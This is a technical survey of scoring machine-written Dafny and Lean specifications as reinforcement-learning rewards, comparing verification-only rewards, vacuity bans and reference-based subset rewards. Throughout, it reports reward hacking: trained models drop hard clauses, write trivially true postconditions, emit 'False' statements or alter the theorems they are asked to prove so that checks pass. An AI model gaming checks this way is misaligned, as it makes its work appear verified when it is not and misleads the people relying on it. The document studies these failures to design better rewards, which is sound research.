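# Scoring Machine-Written Specifications as a Training Reward for Verified Code

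## What does a verifier's acceptance tell us about a specification?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a written specification requires. The proof covers every input, not just the ones somebody thought to test. But verification is laborious. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write formal specifications for 50 entry-level programs.

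Language models can now write specifications and proofs as well as code, and several research groups train them to do this by reinforcement learning, with a program verifier supplying the reward. The verifier tries to prove automatically that a program satisfies its specification, which is inexpensive and needs no human judge. But it checks only whether the program matches the specification, so a model that writes its own specification can earn the reward by specifying very little. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding reward terms. Some compare the model's specification with an existing one or test it on wrong outputs. Others test it against deliberately altered programs or check whether it is specific enough to determine what the program does.

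### The parts of a verified program

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, illustrate it with a method called Max, which returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or -1 if the array is empty. With a full specification, a version of Max looks like this:

```
method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1                    // empty array
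  ensures a.Length > 0 ==> m in a[..]                  // membership
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m  // upper bound
{
  if a.Length == 0 { return -1; }
  m := a[0];                                           // largest so far
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length                       // bounds on i
    invariant m in a[..]                               // membership
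    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m     // upper bound so far
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The executable lines inside the braces are the implementation. The three "ensures" lines form the postcondition, which says that the output must be -1 for an empty array, must otherwise be a member of the array, and must be at least as large as every element. A "requires" line would add a precondition, which restricts the inputs. Max has none, so its specification covers every array. The "invariant" lines are proof annotations, which only help the verifier and have no effect when the program runs.

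Dafny turns the method and its annotations into proof obligations, logical formulas that must hold, and passes them to an automatic solver. According to Dafny's introductory guide, acceptance means that the method meets its postcondition on every input that meets its precondition. It also means that the method terminates, except for specially marked loops, and never hits a runtime error such as an index out of bounds. Without running the loop, the solver proves that each invariant holds on entry and that each pass preserves it. After the loop, it can use only the invariants and the fact that the loop has ended.

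The annotations therefore have to be strong enough to prove the specification. Without the line "invariant m in a[..]", Dafny rejects the method because nothing connects the loop to the postcondition that the result is a member of the array, even though the program still satisfies that postcondition. If the matching "ensures" line is also deleted, Dafny accepts the method again. A weaker specification needs less proof, so it is easier to get accepted.

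A rejection is therefore hard to interpret. According to the guide, the two main causes are that the specification is inconsistent with the code or that the verifier cannot find a proof that exists. Acceptance shows that the code satisfies the specification, but not how much the specification requires.

### Specifications as sets of behaviours

Huang and colleagues make this precise for deterministic methods, which always return the same output for the same input. Treat a behaviour as a pair (x, y) of an input and an output. The program P has a set of behaviours, ⟦P⟧, containing the pairs it actually produces. A specification S has a set too, containing the pairs it admits:

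⟦S⟧ = { (x, y) : Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y) }

The specification is sound if ⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧, meaning that it allows everything the program does. It is complete if ⟦S⟧ ⊆ ⟦P⟧, meaning that the program does everything the specification allows. Dafny's acceptance establishes soundness but not completeness. For example, given suitable invariants, Dafny can accept several specifications of Max, including some that are far from complete.

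| Specification of Max | Outputs admitted for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | Outputs admitted for [] |
|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | any integer | any integer |
| the result is at least every element | 5 or anything larger | any integer |
| all three "ensures" clauses | 5 | -1 |
| all three, plus `requires a.Length > 0` | 5 | any integer |
| all three, plus `requires false` | any integer | any integer |

Only the specification with all three clauses and no precondition is complete. "Ensures true" is vacuous because any method that terminates without errors satisfies it. Requiring the result to be at least as large as every element is stronger, but it still allows 100 as the maximum of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. It also allows any output for an empty array, since a claim about every element of an empty array is always true.

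The last two rows of the table have a perfect postcondition, but their preconditions weaken the specification. An implication with a false left side is true, so ⟦S⟧ includes every conceivable output for each input that the precondition excludes. Requiring a non-empty array removes the guarantee of -1 for an empty one, and requiring "false" removes every guarantee. A precondition that is too narrow therefore weakens a specification in the same way as a postcondition that is too loose, and a reward that checks only postconditions will miss the weakness that comes from preconditions.

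A specification S is stronger than a specification T if S implies T but T does not imply S, or in terms of sets, if ⟦S⟧ is a strict subset of ⟦T⟧. Some pairs of specifications have no order. For example, "the result is a member of the array, if there is one" and "the result is at least every element" each exclude outputs that the other allows, so neither is stronger. The strongest specification that a deterministic program can satisfy is the complete one. A specification of Max that required an output of 5 for every array would also be very strong, but Dafny would reject it because the program does not satisfy it.

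Completeness in this sense measures how tightly a specification describes one program, but what that program does may differ from what anyone wanted. Somebody maintaining Max might prefer to leave the result for an empty array unspecified so they can change the -1 later. If the program has a bug, its complete specification describes the bug. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) documents this risk with a benchmark of 1,403 C programs. When the implementation was wrong, models sometimes produced specifications that still passed verification, either because the specifications were weak or because they followed the faulty code.

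Other papers use "soundness" and "completeness" for different relations, and some swap the two meanings. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of model-written specifications for Rust programs, calls a specification sound if it admits only correct behaviour, and complete if it admits all correct behaviour. Huang and colleagues would call "the result is at least every element" sound and incomplete, while Wang and colleagues would call it unsound and complete. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 tasks in the language Lean, uses the words in the same sense as *VerusEval* but defines them over sets of programs. A sound specification is one that only correct programs satisfy, and a reference specification determines which programs are correct. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) judges specifications against the informal description of the task. Lahiri (2024),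 in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, judges them against tests. There a sound specification agrees with every test, and completeness is the fraction of altered test outputs that the specification excludes. Yan and colleagues also apply the words to the verifier itself, calling Dafny's prover sound because it never accepts an invalid specification, and incomplete because it sometimes fails to confirm a valid one.

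### What a weak specification costs

A loose specification causes problems in code that calls the method. Dafny checks methods one at a time, and when it checks a method that calls Max, it uses only the specification of Max, not the body. Dafny's guide demonstrates this with an absolute value method whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. A caller passes 3 to the method and asserts that the result is 3. Dafny rejects the assertion, even though the body returns 3, because a body that always returned 0 would satisfy the same postcondition.

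Max behaves the same way. If its specification guarantees only a result at least as large as every element, a caller that then searches the array for that result cannot prove that the search will succeed. If the specification requires a non-empty array, each caller must first prove that its own array is non-empty. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports real cases of weak specifications affecting callers in an analysis of 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. Some method bodies verified, but the test assertions that called them failed because the postconditions were weak or missing.

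Wang and colleagues give an idea of how common the problem is. They collected 13,716 files for 762 tasks in Verus, a verifier for Rust. Each file pairs an implementation with a specification and proof from one of five language models. Verus accepted about half. Of the 7,081 accepted files fit for scoring, 42.3% were not flagged by any of three further checks, which tested for vacuity, correct handling of sample inputs and outputs, and logical agreement with a reference specification. A typical failure resembles Max. A method returns a shortest list from a collection, but its accepted specification fixes the length of the result without requiring the result to come from the collection, so it allows [9] for a collection holding [1, 2] and [3].

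The 42.3% figure is probably somewhat too high, because more than half of the flagged files were flagged only because Verus failed to prove an implication, and a failed proof does not demonstrate a difference. Acceptance is also somewhat informative. Verus proved 46.8% of accepted specifications equivalent to the reference, compared with 14.5% of those whose files compiled but failed at the proof stage. Outright vacuity was rare, occurring in 104 of the 7,081 files. However, the models in this study worked from prompts and had no verification reward to pursue. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) similarly measures verifier acceptance and the specification's semantic fidelity separately for Dafny code.

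### Three settings

How much a verifier's acceptance tells us also depends on which parts the model writes. In the program-given setting, the model receives an implementation and adds the specification and proof annotations. Ye and colleagues call this specification inference from code. *Re:Form* and *SpecRL* both train models to do it, and in both the model returns the whole program with its additions in place. Yan and colleagues chose this format because existing models struggled to output only the clauses and their positions. Because the implementation is fixed, the verifier rejects any guarantee the code does not meet, but it can still accept a specification that guarantees too little.

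That anchor is missing in the end-to-end setting, where the model starts from a description in ordinary language and writes the implementation, specification and proof. Lahiri discusses an early dataset of this kind, built by having GPT-4 and other models write Dafny specifications and implementations for short programming tasks and keeping the pairs that Dafny could prove. This filter lets "ensures true" through, and requiring completeness would not fix it. If the task is to find a maximum, a model could write a method that always returns 0, with the postcondition that the result equals 0. The specification is sound and complete for that method, but neither has anything to do with the task. A useful check has to compare the pair with something outside it. In their end-to-end task, Ye and colleagues require a proof that the model's code satisfies a specification that people have checked,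 so a model gains nothing by making its own code and specification trivially identical.

In the specification-given setting, the model receives a specification that it must return unchanged, and writes the rest. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models on two such tasks in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. In the first, the model receives a correct implementation and writes only the proof annotations. In the second, it writes both the implementation and the annotations. A model can cheat on either task by loosening a postcondition or narrowing a precondition in the specification, which Ma and colleagues describe as changing the question. Their training environment therefore extracts the specification from each submission and compares it with the original. With that check in place, the strength of the result depends on whoever wrote the original specification.

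### Turning the verdict into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and training raises the probability of outputs that score well. The simplest rule for verified code is a verification reward, such as 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it does not. Both *Re:Form* and *SpecRL* train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it for mathematics problems. For each prompt the model samples a group of n answers with rewards r₁ to rₙ, and each answer receives an advantage:

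Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where "std" is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The group's own average serves as the baseline, which spares the cost of training a second model to predict rewards.

Suppose the model samples four annotated versions of Max, the same group size that *Re:Form* uses. The first has the vacuous specification "ensures true", the second requires the result to be at least as large as every element, the third has the full specification with all its invariants, and the fourth has the full specification but lacks the invariant about membership. Dafny accepts the first three. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each accepted version gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the rejected one gets −1.73. The vacuous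 specification gets the same reward as the complete one, while the only version penalized is one line short of the complete one.

If Dafny accepts all four, they receive equal rewards and none gains on the others, however much their specifications differ in strength. If it accepts only "ensures true", that version alone receives a positive advantage, +1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantage in such lopsided groups, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a later proposal to drop the division, though this means learning less from rare successes on hard prompts. With or without the division, the formula can't separate two accepted specifications that have the same reward. Weak specifications also need less proof, so they tend to pass and receive positive advantages more often. Yan and colleagues saw specifications weaken when they trained on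 the verdict alone.

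## What do models write when only the verifier's verdict is rewarded?

To see how a verification reward can favour weak specifications, suppose a model samples eight annotated versions of a program, the group size that Huang and colleagues use. Two have weak specifications, and Dafny accepts them. The other six have stronger specifications, but each lacks an invariant or assertion that the proof needs, so Dafny rejects them. With two rewards of 1 and six of 0, the GRPO formula gives:

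```
mean                     = 2/8                  = 0.25
std                      = √(0.25 × 0.75)       ≈ 0.433
advantage, weak          = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433   ≈ +1.73
advantage, strong        = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433   ≈ −0.58
```

Training therefore makes the two weak specifications more likely and the six stronger ones less likely. The six score the same as false specifications, even if all of them are true of the program and each proof is missing only one line.

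Partial credit for code that compiles doesn't change this. Suppose every version compiles and gets 0.2 for it, and the accepted ones get another 0.3. The rewards are 0.5 and 0.2, but the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58, because the formula subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

The same thing happens on average over many groups. Let weak specifications pass with probability p and strong ones with probability q, and let w be the share of samples that are weak. The average reward is wp + (1 − w)q. Weak specifications earn (1 − w)(p − q) more than this on average, which is positive whenever they pass more often than strong ones. The pressure towards weak specifications depends on how much harder the strong proofs are for the model, and would vanish if the model could prove both equally well. Nothing in the reward favours strong specifications, since one that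 passes earns no more than a weak one that passes.

### Re:Form's comparison

Yan and colleagues tested this by training the same models with different rewards. Their main comparison uses a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 3,000 annotated Dafny programs, ran reinforcement learning on another 4,500, and evaluated it on 512 held-out programs. One run rewarded only compilation and verification, while another added the subset reward, which the model earns when Dafny proves its specification at least as strong as a reference. The spec superiority rate is the share of outputs that meet this standard.

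With the verification reward alone, verification success rose from 48.0% to 85.2%. Yan and colleagues report that the spec superiority rate kept falling as this training went on, but their results table still puts the trained model above the fine-tuned model it started from, at 30.7% against 26.6%. The weakening is easier to see among the accepted outputs alone. Yan and colleagues treat "superior" as a grade above "verified", so dividing the superiority rate by the verification rate gives the share of accepted specifications that match or beat the reference.

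| Model size | Verified: fine-tuned → verification reward | Superior: fine-tuned → verification reward | Superior as a share of verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 41.6% → 86.0% | 22.1% → 27.0% | 53% → 31% |
| 3B | 48.0% → 85.2% | 26.6% → 30.7% | 55% → 36% |
| 7B | 53.3% → 89.1% | 27.9% → 30.7% | 52% → 34% |
| 14B | 62.9% → 92.6% | 34.2% → 37.3% | 54% → 40% |

For the 3B model, verified outputs rose by 37.2 percentage points, but superior ones rose by only 4.1. So for roughly nine in ten of the additional accepted outputs, Dafny could not prove the specification as strong as the reference. Some of those specifications may be strong enough even though Dafny failed to prove it. But the 3B run with the subset reward was subject to the same proof failures, and about 60% of its accepted specifications were superior, so reinforcement learning does not by itself lower that share.

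The share also fell least for the largest model, by 14 points, and most for the 1.5B model, by 22. This pattern would follow from the arithmetic above if larger models are better at proving strong specifications, although four model sizes provide only limited evidence.

Huang and colleagues found no such weakening when they trained a 1.5B model without the test-based part of their reward, which left credit for usable output, compilation and verification. The model's specifications rejected 19.1% of a set of deliberately wrong outputs, compared with 17.8% for the fine-tuned model it started from. This measure also counts specifications that fail verification, so some of the gain may come from more outputs compiling. The run also seems to have kept a rule that gives vacuous specifications no reward, since Huang and colleagues describe removing only the test stage. The two results are therefore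 compatible, but they don't show how much a verification reward weakens specifications once vacuous ones get no reward.

### Dropped clauses and empty ones

Yan and colleagues report that the model exploited the verification reward by leaving out clauses it could not verify and by writing trivial ones.

One of their examples shows the first. A method searches a square grid for a princess, marked "p", and returns her position. The reference specification requires that the grid contain a princess, and guarantees that the returned position lies inside the grid and that the cell there holds "p". The model trained on the verification reward wrote one postcondition:

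```
ensures -1 <= position.0 < n && -1 <= position.1 < n
```

The model dropped the clause about the cell, which was the only one that required the method to find anything. A method that always returned (0, 0) would satisfy the remaining clauses. The model also dropped the requirement that a princess be present. That change alone is an improvement because the specification now covers more inputs, and the lower bound of -1 appears to allow for grids without a princess. Proving that a number stays within a range usually takes a simple loop invariant, whereas proving that a stored position points to the right cell requires tracking the grid's contents through the search.

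The trivial specifications look stranger. One belongs to a constructor for a game board, which creates an array of nine cells and sets a flag called Valid to true. Its fifteen postconditions include:

```
ensures 500 <= 5000
ensures "abc" == "abc"
ensures 11 > 10
```

None of the fifteen refers to the cells or the flag. A useful specification would have included the facts that the array has length nine and that Valid is true. Yan and colleagues describe all fifteen as trivially true, but one, as printed, is the false claim that u + v differs from itself. Dafny would reject it, so the listing probably contains an error.

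Another example converts an arithmetic expression into reverse Polish notation, in which operators follow the numbers they act on. The first part of one postcondition requires every token in the output to be a number, which would be false for most expressions, but the postcondition ends with "|| true" ("or true"), so it holds for any output. The specification also requires the output's length to be at least zero, which is true of any sequence. It does not constrain the order of the tokens or require the output to have the same value as the input.

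These listings illustrate the behaviour but don't show how common it was. *Re:Form* attributes such specifications to the verification reward in its main text, but its appendix labels the examples as from "before and after training" without identifying the run that produced each one.

### Weak specifications without the reward

Models also write weak specifications when they haven't been trained on a verifier's verdict. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) prompted three general-purpose models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, to add whatever VeriFast needed to verify each of 303 C functions from 60 programs. VeriFast is a verifier specialized for programs that manipulate memory.

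Each of the 303 functions came in three versions. The first described the intended behaviour in ordinary language, the second gave it as a formal contract (a precondition and postcondition), and the third added details needed for verification, such as limits on integers. Three models each produced one output per version, for a total of 2,727. At least two researchers compared each output's contract with the behaviour stated in the input.

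| Input | Equivalent | Strengthened | Weakened | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 649 | 103 | 114 | 43 |
| Formal contract | 859 | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| Formal contract with details | 867 | 18 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 2,375 | 146 | 116 | 90 |

Almost all the weakening happened when the model had to write the contract itself. About one in eight contracts written from ordinary language was weaker than the description, and nearly as many were stronger. Across all inputs, Gemini strengthened 72 contracts and weakened 17, while GPT-4o strengthened 44 and weakened 56.

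These counts are approximate because agreement between the raters was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements came from ambiguous descriptions. VeriFast accepted 855 of the 2,727 outputs. Fan and colleagues do not report whether weakened contracts passed more often than the others.

Dafny code written by older models has the same problem. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) built a tool that certifies whether a specification allows more than one output for some valid input. They applied it to 218 verified methods that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had written for short programming tasks. It certified 51 of the specifications (23%) as weak.

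The model already writes weak specifications before it is trained on the verdict, and this training makes them more common. In *Re:Form*, about 45% of the fine-tuned 3B model's accepted specifications fell short of the reference, and the verification reward raised this to about 64%. When Yan and colleagues sampled that fine-tuned model 128 times on a program, most outputs included only some of the postconditions that Dafny could verify. GRPO adjusts the probabilities of outputs the model already produces, so it could reinforce these incomplete specifications. Without a reward, as in the VeriFast study, errors can go in both directions, but a verification reward favours the errors that make the proof easier.

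Amplification is harder to establish for the emptiest specifications. The prompted models that Wang and colleagues studied rarely wrote them, and Yan and colleagues do not count them before and after training. But training did produce empty answers in a related experiment. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B model to translate mathematical problems into Lean statements. The full reward required the statement to pass Lean's syntax check and a language model to judge it faithful to the problem. Without the second requirement, the model learned to write the same irrelevant statement for every problem. In the paper's example, the theorem claims "False", with a placeholder for the proof. All of the model's outputs passed the syntax check, but none was faithful.

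A verifier is stricter than a syntax check. Dafny, for example, would reject "ensures false" for a program that terminates, but it would still accept "ensures true". In a related case, *GAR* (2025) found that a model trained to prove Lean theorems began simplifying the statements it was supposed to prove. By the fourth step of training, it had modified 74% of them at least once. With a penalty for modification, the figure stayed below 40%.

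### Banning vacuous clauses

The simplest remedy is to give vacuous specifications no reward. *SpecRL* gives a score of zero to any output containing a clause such as "ensures true" or "requires false", even if Dafny accepts it. Huang and colleagues added the rule because an empty specification that verifies can otherwise outscore a serious attempt that fails to verify.

The rule can reverse the advantages in the group of eight. If the two accepted specifications are "ensures true", they now score 0, while the six serious but failed attempts still score 0.2 for compiling. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so the failed attempts get an advantage of +0.58 and the vacuous specifications get −1.73. Without credit for compiling, all eight would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

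A ban on the word "true" is easy to get around with a statement such as "11 > 10". A better check would have Dafny try to prove the postcondition for an arbitrary output, with no program involved. If the proof succeeds, the postcondition rules out nothing. This would catch the true statements about constants in the board example and the clauses ending in "|| true". Impossible preconditions need a separate check. Silva and colleagues assume the precondition and add "assert false". If Dafny can prove the assertion, no input satisfies the precondition. *AlphaVerus* (2024), an earlier system that improves its own generation of verified code, instead uses a critique module to filter out trivial programs and ones that do not match the task.

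None of the logical checks would catch the specification "the result is at least zero". It is true for Max on every non-empty array because the elements are natural numbers. It excludes negative outputs, so it isn't vacuous, but it allows 0, 3 or 100 as the maximum of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. Huang and colleagues use a version that also requires the array to have more than one element. Their version accepts 5 as the maximum of [3, 1, 2]. It also accepts 3 as the maximum of [5], because the precondition excludes that array.

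Silva and colleagues found the same clause, that the result is at least zero, in an existing benchmark. It is the only postcondition of a method that calculates the fewest rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The benchmark labelled this specification strong. Their tool replaced the whole body with "result := 0", and Dafny still accepted the method. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

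Banning this clause as well would be a mistake, because "the result is at least zero" is a sensible part of a specification for absolute value when another clause says the result equals the input or its negation. Whether a specification is too weak depends on all its clauses together and on what the program does.

Trivial specifications may also be a small part of the problem. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures from a 3B model trained with the subset reward and classed 60 as weak specifications, 51 as unverifiable, and only 4 as trivial. The subset reward had already discouraged trivial specifications, so their share could be higher under a verification reward alone. But even a perfect ban on them would not catch the 60 weak ones. If the two accepted specifications in the group of eight guarantee only that the result is at least zero, they pass the ban and their advantage is again +1.73.

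## How can a generated specification be scored against a reference specification?

A ban on empty clauses still lets some weak specifications through. To catch them, a reward needs a standard for how strong the specification of a given program should be. Yan and colleagues use a reference specification as that standard, and give their subset reward only when the generated specification is at least as strong as the reference.

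### The two checks

Call the reference specification R and the generated one G. Dafny has to prove two implications:

```
1.  R_pre ⇒ G_pre
2.  R_pre ⇒ (G_post ⇒ R_post)
```

A generated specification G can be scored against a reference specification R by checking whether G covers every input that R covers and whether, on those inputs, G allows no output that R forbids.

Suppose the reference for Max covers only non-empty arrays:

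```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures m in a[..]
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
```

The full specification of Max, which has three "ensures" clauses and no precondition, passes both checks. Having no precondition means requiring "true", which "a.Length > 0" implies, so the first check holds. For the second, we assume that the array is non-empty and that the three clauses hold. The clause about empty arrays then has no effect. The next clause guarantees that m is in the array if the array is non-empty, which gives the reference's first postcondition. The last clause is identical to the reference's second postcondition.

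Huang and colleagues give an example of a weak specification. It passes the first check because it has the same precondition as the reference, but it fails the second because it guarantees only that the result is at least as large as every element. For the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], an output of 100 satisfies that guarantee but violates the reference, which requires the result to be in the array.

A specification can also fail the first check, which is how the subset reward catches preconditions that are too narrow. For example, a specification that copied both of the reference's postconditions but required more than one element would exclude the array [5], which the reference covers.

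A specification G that passes both checks satisfies ⟦G⟧ ⊆ ⟦R⟧, because R admits every pair (x, y) that G admits. If x does not satisfy R's precondition, R admits the pair regardless of y. If x does satisfy it, then by the first check x also satisfies G's precondition, so y must satisfy G's postcondition and, by the second check, R's postcondition.

Neither implication mentions the program. The specification "ensures false" would pass both, because a false statement implies everything, so Dafny must also verify the program against G. Together, the three proofs give:

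⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦G⟧ ⊆ ⟦R⟧

If the reference is complete, ⟦R⟧ equals ⟦P⟧, so G must be complete too, but G can be as loose as the reference when the reference is loose.

### Training against Claude's specifications

This reward needs a reference specification for every training program, and few exist. Yan and colleagues had only about 1,200 Dafny programs from public sources after cleaning. They got most of their data by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate Python functions into Dafny and write the specifications. Claude had succeeded on 55 of 100 samples, the most of the eight models they compared. When Dafny rejected a program, Claude received the error messages and tried again, up to ten times.

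This produced 20,000 annotated programs. People designed the prompts and spot-checked the output, but they did not write or review each specification. The only check applied to every specification was whether Dafny accepted it, and the subset reward is meant to correct the weakness of that check.

The 3,000 programs for fine-tuning and the 4,500 for reinforcement learning came from this set. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer without first reasoning in ordinary language. Training the largest model with the subset reward took about 36 hours on 64 GPUs. The table uses the 512 held-out programs to compare models trained on the verification reward alone with models that also received the subset reward.

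| Model size | Verified: without → with subset reward | Superior: without → with | Superior as a share of verified, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 92.8% → 65.8% | 20.7% → 30.1% | 46% |
| 1.5B | 86.0% → 72.4% | 27.0% → 40.4% | 56% |
| 3B | 85.2% → 75.0% | 30.7% → 44.7% | 60% |
| 7B | 89.1% → 78.1% | 30.7% → 49.8% | 64% |
| 14B | 92.6% → 85.9% | 37.3% → 55.3% | 64% |

The subset reward lowered verification success at every model size, by 27 percentage points for the smallest model and about 7 for the largest, probably because specifications as strong as the reference require harder proofs, which fail more often. But the share of outputs that matched or beat the reference rose by between 9 and 19 points. For the four larger models, the share of accepted specifications that matched or beat the reference also ended above its level before reinforcement learning, which was between 52% and 55%,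 so the reward did more than stop the weakening that the verification reward had caused.

The main version of the method adds two terms that keep the model's outputs varied. With them, the 14B model scores slightly lower on a single attempt, at 84.0% verified and 53.9% superior. Yan and colleagues accept this because the variety lets their models succeed on more programs when they get 128 attempts. However, training became unstable and collapsed after about 100 steps.

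Results were weaker on DafnyComp, a harder benchmark for which Yan and colleagues joined LeetCode functions into chains, so that a specification has to account for how several functions interact. On 300 of these programs, the 14B model's verification success rate rose from 8.3% after fine-tuning to 14.0% after reinforcement learning. Claude, which had written the training data, had a rate of 2.7%. The 14B model's spec superiority rate rose from 4.7% to 7.7%.

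The last result is an increase from about 14 programs to about 23, which Yan and colleagues describe as a relative gain of 63.8%. The share of accepted specifications that were superior hardly changed, going from about 56% to 55%. On these programs, reinforcement learning helped the model get more specifications accepted, but the accepted ones were no more likely to match the reference.

### Where the comparison loses information

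The subset reward is all or nothing. The next table shows which specifications of Max would earn it against two references, assuming that Dafny accepts all four. One reference is complete, and the other requires only that the result be at least as large as every element.

| Specification of Max | Against the complete reference | Against the weak reference |
|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | fails | fails |
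| the result is at least every element | fails | passes |
| the same, and it is a member of any non-empty array | fails | passes |
| all three "ensures" clauses | passes | passes |

Scoring against the complete reference gives no credit for coming close, so a specification that lacks only the clause about empty arrays scores no better than "ensures true". If a group of samples contains just the first three specifications, GRPO gets no training signal from the differences between them.

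With the weak reference, the last three specifications all get the same reward. Training then favours the weakest of them, as a verification reward would, because it is the easiest to prove. The reference keeps training from favouring even weaker specifications, but it gives no extra reward for stronger ones.

Dafny can also fail to prove an implication that is true. One of Yan and colleagues' examples is a program that adds up the integers from 0 to n, with the postcondition that the result equals n(n + 1)/2. A model could instead define the sum recursively and guarantee that the result equals the recursive sum. The two guarantees are equivalent for n ≥ 0, but proving this takes induction. Dafny may not find the proof without a lemma, and the specification would then lose the reward. Such failures were common in the Verus study by Wang and colleagues. They may also push a model to phrase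 its specifications as Claude does, since an implication between two similar formulas is easier to prove.

### Errors in the references

If a reference specification claims something false about the program, no specification can both verify and imply the reference, so the model can never earn the reward. If the reference is too weak, weak specifications earn the reward. In *Re:Form*, Dafny accepted the reference specifications that Claude wrote, which rules out false references but not weak ones.

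Even specifications written by experts contain such errors. *Clover* (2023) could handle 33 of the 50 expert-written programs in a benchmark called DafnySynthesis, and found six of them incorrect. In five, the description contradicted the precondition, and in one, the postcondition was trivial. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) examined the same 50 programs. They count five of the earlier six (10% of the 50), leaving out one whose only fault was in its description, and report errors or ambiguities in another nine (18%).

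Some of these flaws are serious. One method checks whether a list occurs inside another, and its only postcondition says that a certain condition implies "true". Since every condition implies "true", this rules out nothing, and "ensures true" would earn the subset reward against it. Another method checks whether an array is sorted. One of its two postconditions says that the answer is "yes" if the array is sorted, and the other says that the array is not sorted if the answer is "no". These are equivalent, and a method that always answers "yes" satisfies both.

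Other flaws are debatable. Two of the repairs only add a guarantee that an array's length stays the same, but array lengths in Dafny can never change. Two more concern what a search returns alongside "not found", which an expert might reasonably leave open. Two further programs had implementation errors or timed out during verification. Without these six, eight of the 50 specifications (16%) are too weak. That still matters for training, because a weak reference affects every sample the model writes for that program.

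### A floor or a target

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on a reference, but say that the model does not learn to imitate it. The reference sets a minimum, and the model can and does write stronger specifications than Claude's.

The reply is logically right, because a specification can pass both checks while guaranteeing more than the reference or covering more inputs, as the full specification of Max does above. But one of Yan and colleagues' main examples is less convincing. For the method that searches a grid for a princess, the model trained with the subset reward wrote two postconditions: if both coordinates of the result are -1, the grid contains no princess, and if neither is -1, the position lies inside the grid and holds "p". This specification covers grids without a princess, which the reference excludes, and Yan and colleagues call it strictly stronger.

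As printed, the specification is not as strong as the reference. The position (-1, 0) has one coordinate equal to -1, so neither postcondition applies and the specification allows it for any grid. The reference forbids it whenever there is a princess, so the second check should fail. The listing may be incomplete, or the explanation may lie in how Yan and colleagues run the comparison. They insert the two implications into the program and have Dafny verify them there. If Dafny considered only positions the program can return, (-1, 0) would never arise, and some specifications could pass without being as strong as the reference.

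An experiment by Zeng and colleagues provides a broader test, though they did not design it as one. They further trained the fine-tuned 14B model from the *Re:Form* project with the subset reward, using 1,770 harder programs derived from LeetCode. Dafny had accepted the reference specifications, but Zeng and colleagues knew these were incomplete. After training, 54% of the model's specifications on a validation set of 200 programs earned the subset reward, but almost none were complete.

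Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from overly simple problems and explored too little. The reward could also explain the result. Yan and colleagues describe the reference as a floor, but once a specification passes a weak reference, strengthening it earns no further reward and risks a failed proof. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but it shows that a model can do well against weak references while its specifications remain far from complete.

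They also suggest that training could proceed in stages, with a stronger specification replacing the original reference. For Max, if the reference requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, a specification that also requires the result to be one of the elements could become the new reference. Later samples would then have to guarantee both properties. In the runs they report, however, Claude's specifications remain the references.

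### Requiring equivalence

A stricter comparison requires implication in both directions, so the generated specification must guarantee everything the reference does and nothing more. The full specification of Max passes the one-way comparison with the reference for non-empty arrays but fails the two-way one, because it also guarantees -1 for an empty array.

Requiring the reference to imply the generated specification, as well as the reverse, would be a poor rule when the model receives a program and the reference is weak, because it would penalize specifications that improve on the reference. When the reference is complete, the extra requirement adds nothing, because a verified specification that implies a complete reference is already equivalent to it. The requirement matters when there is no program to verify against. A model that writes a specification from a description could then make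 it arbitrarily strong, and "ensures false" would pass a one-way comparison with any reference that had no precondition.

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, use two-way equivalence for this setting. CLEVER is a benchmark, not a training reward, and consists of 161 Python programming problems adapted to Lean. The model reads a description and writes a specification without seeing the reference. It then has to prove this theorem:

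```
∀ impl, (∀ x, reference impl x) ↔ (∀ x, generated impl x)
```

Any implementation that meets one specification on all inputs also meets the other. In a second stage, the model writes an implementation and proves that it satisfies the reference specification.

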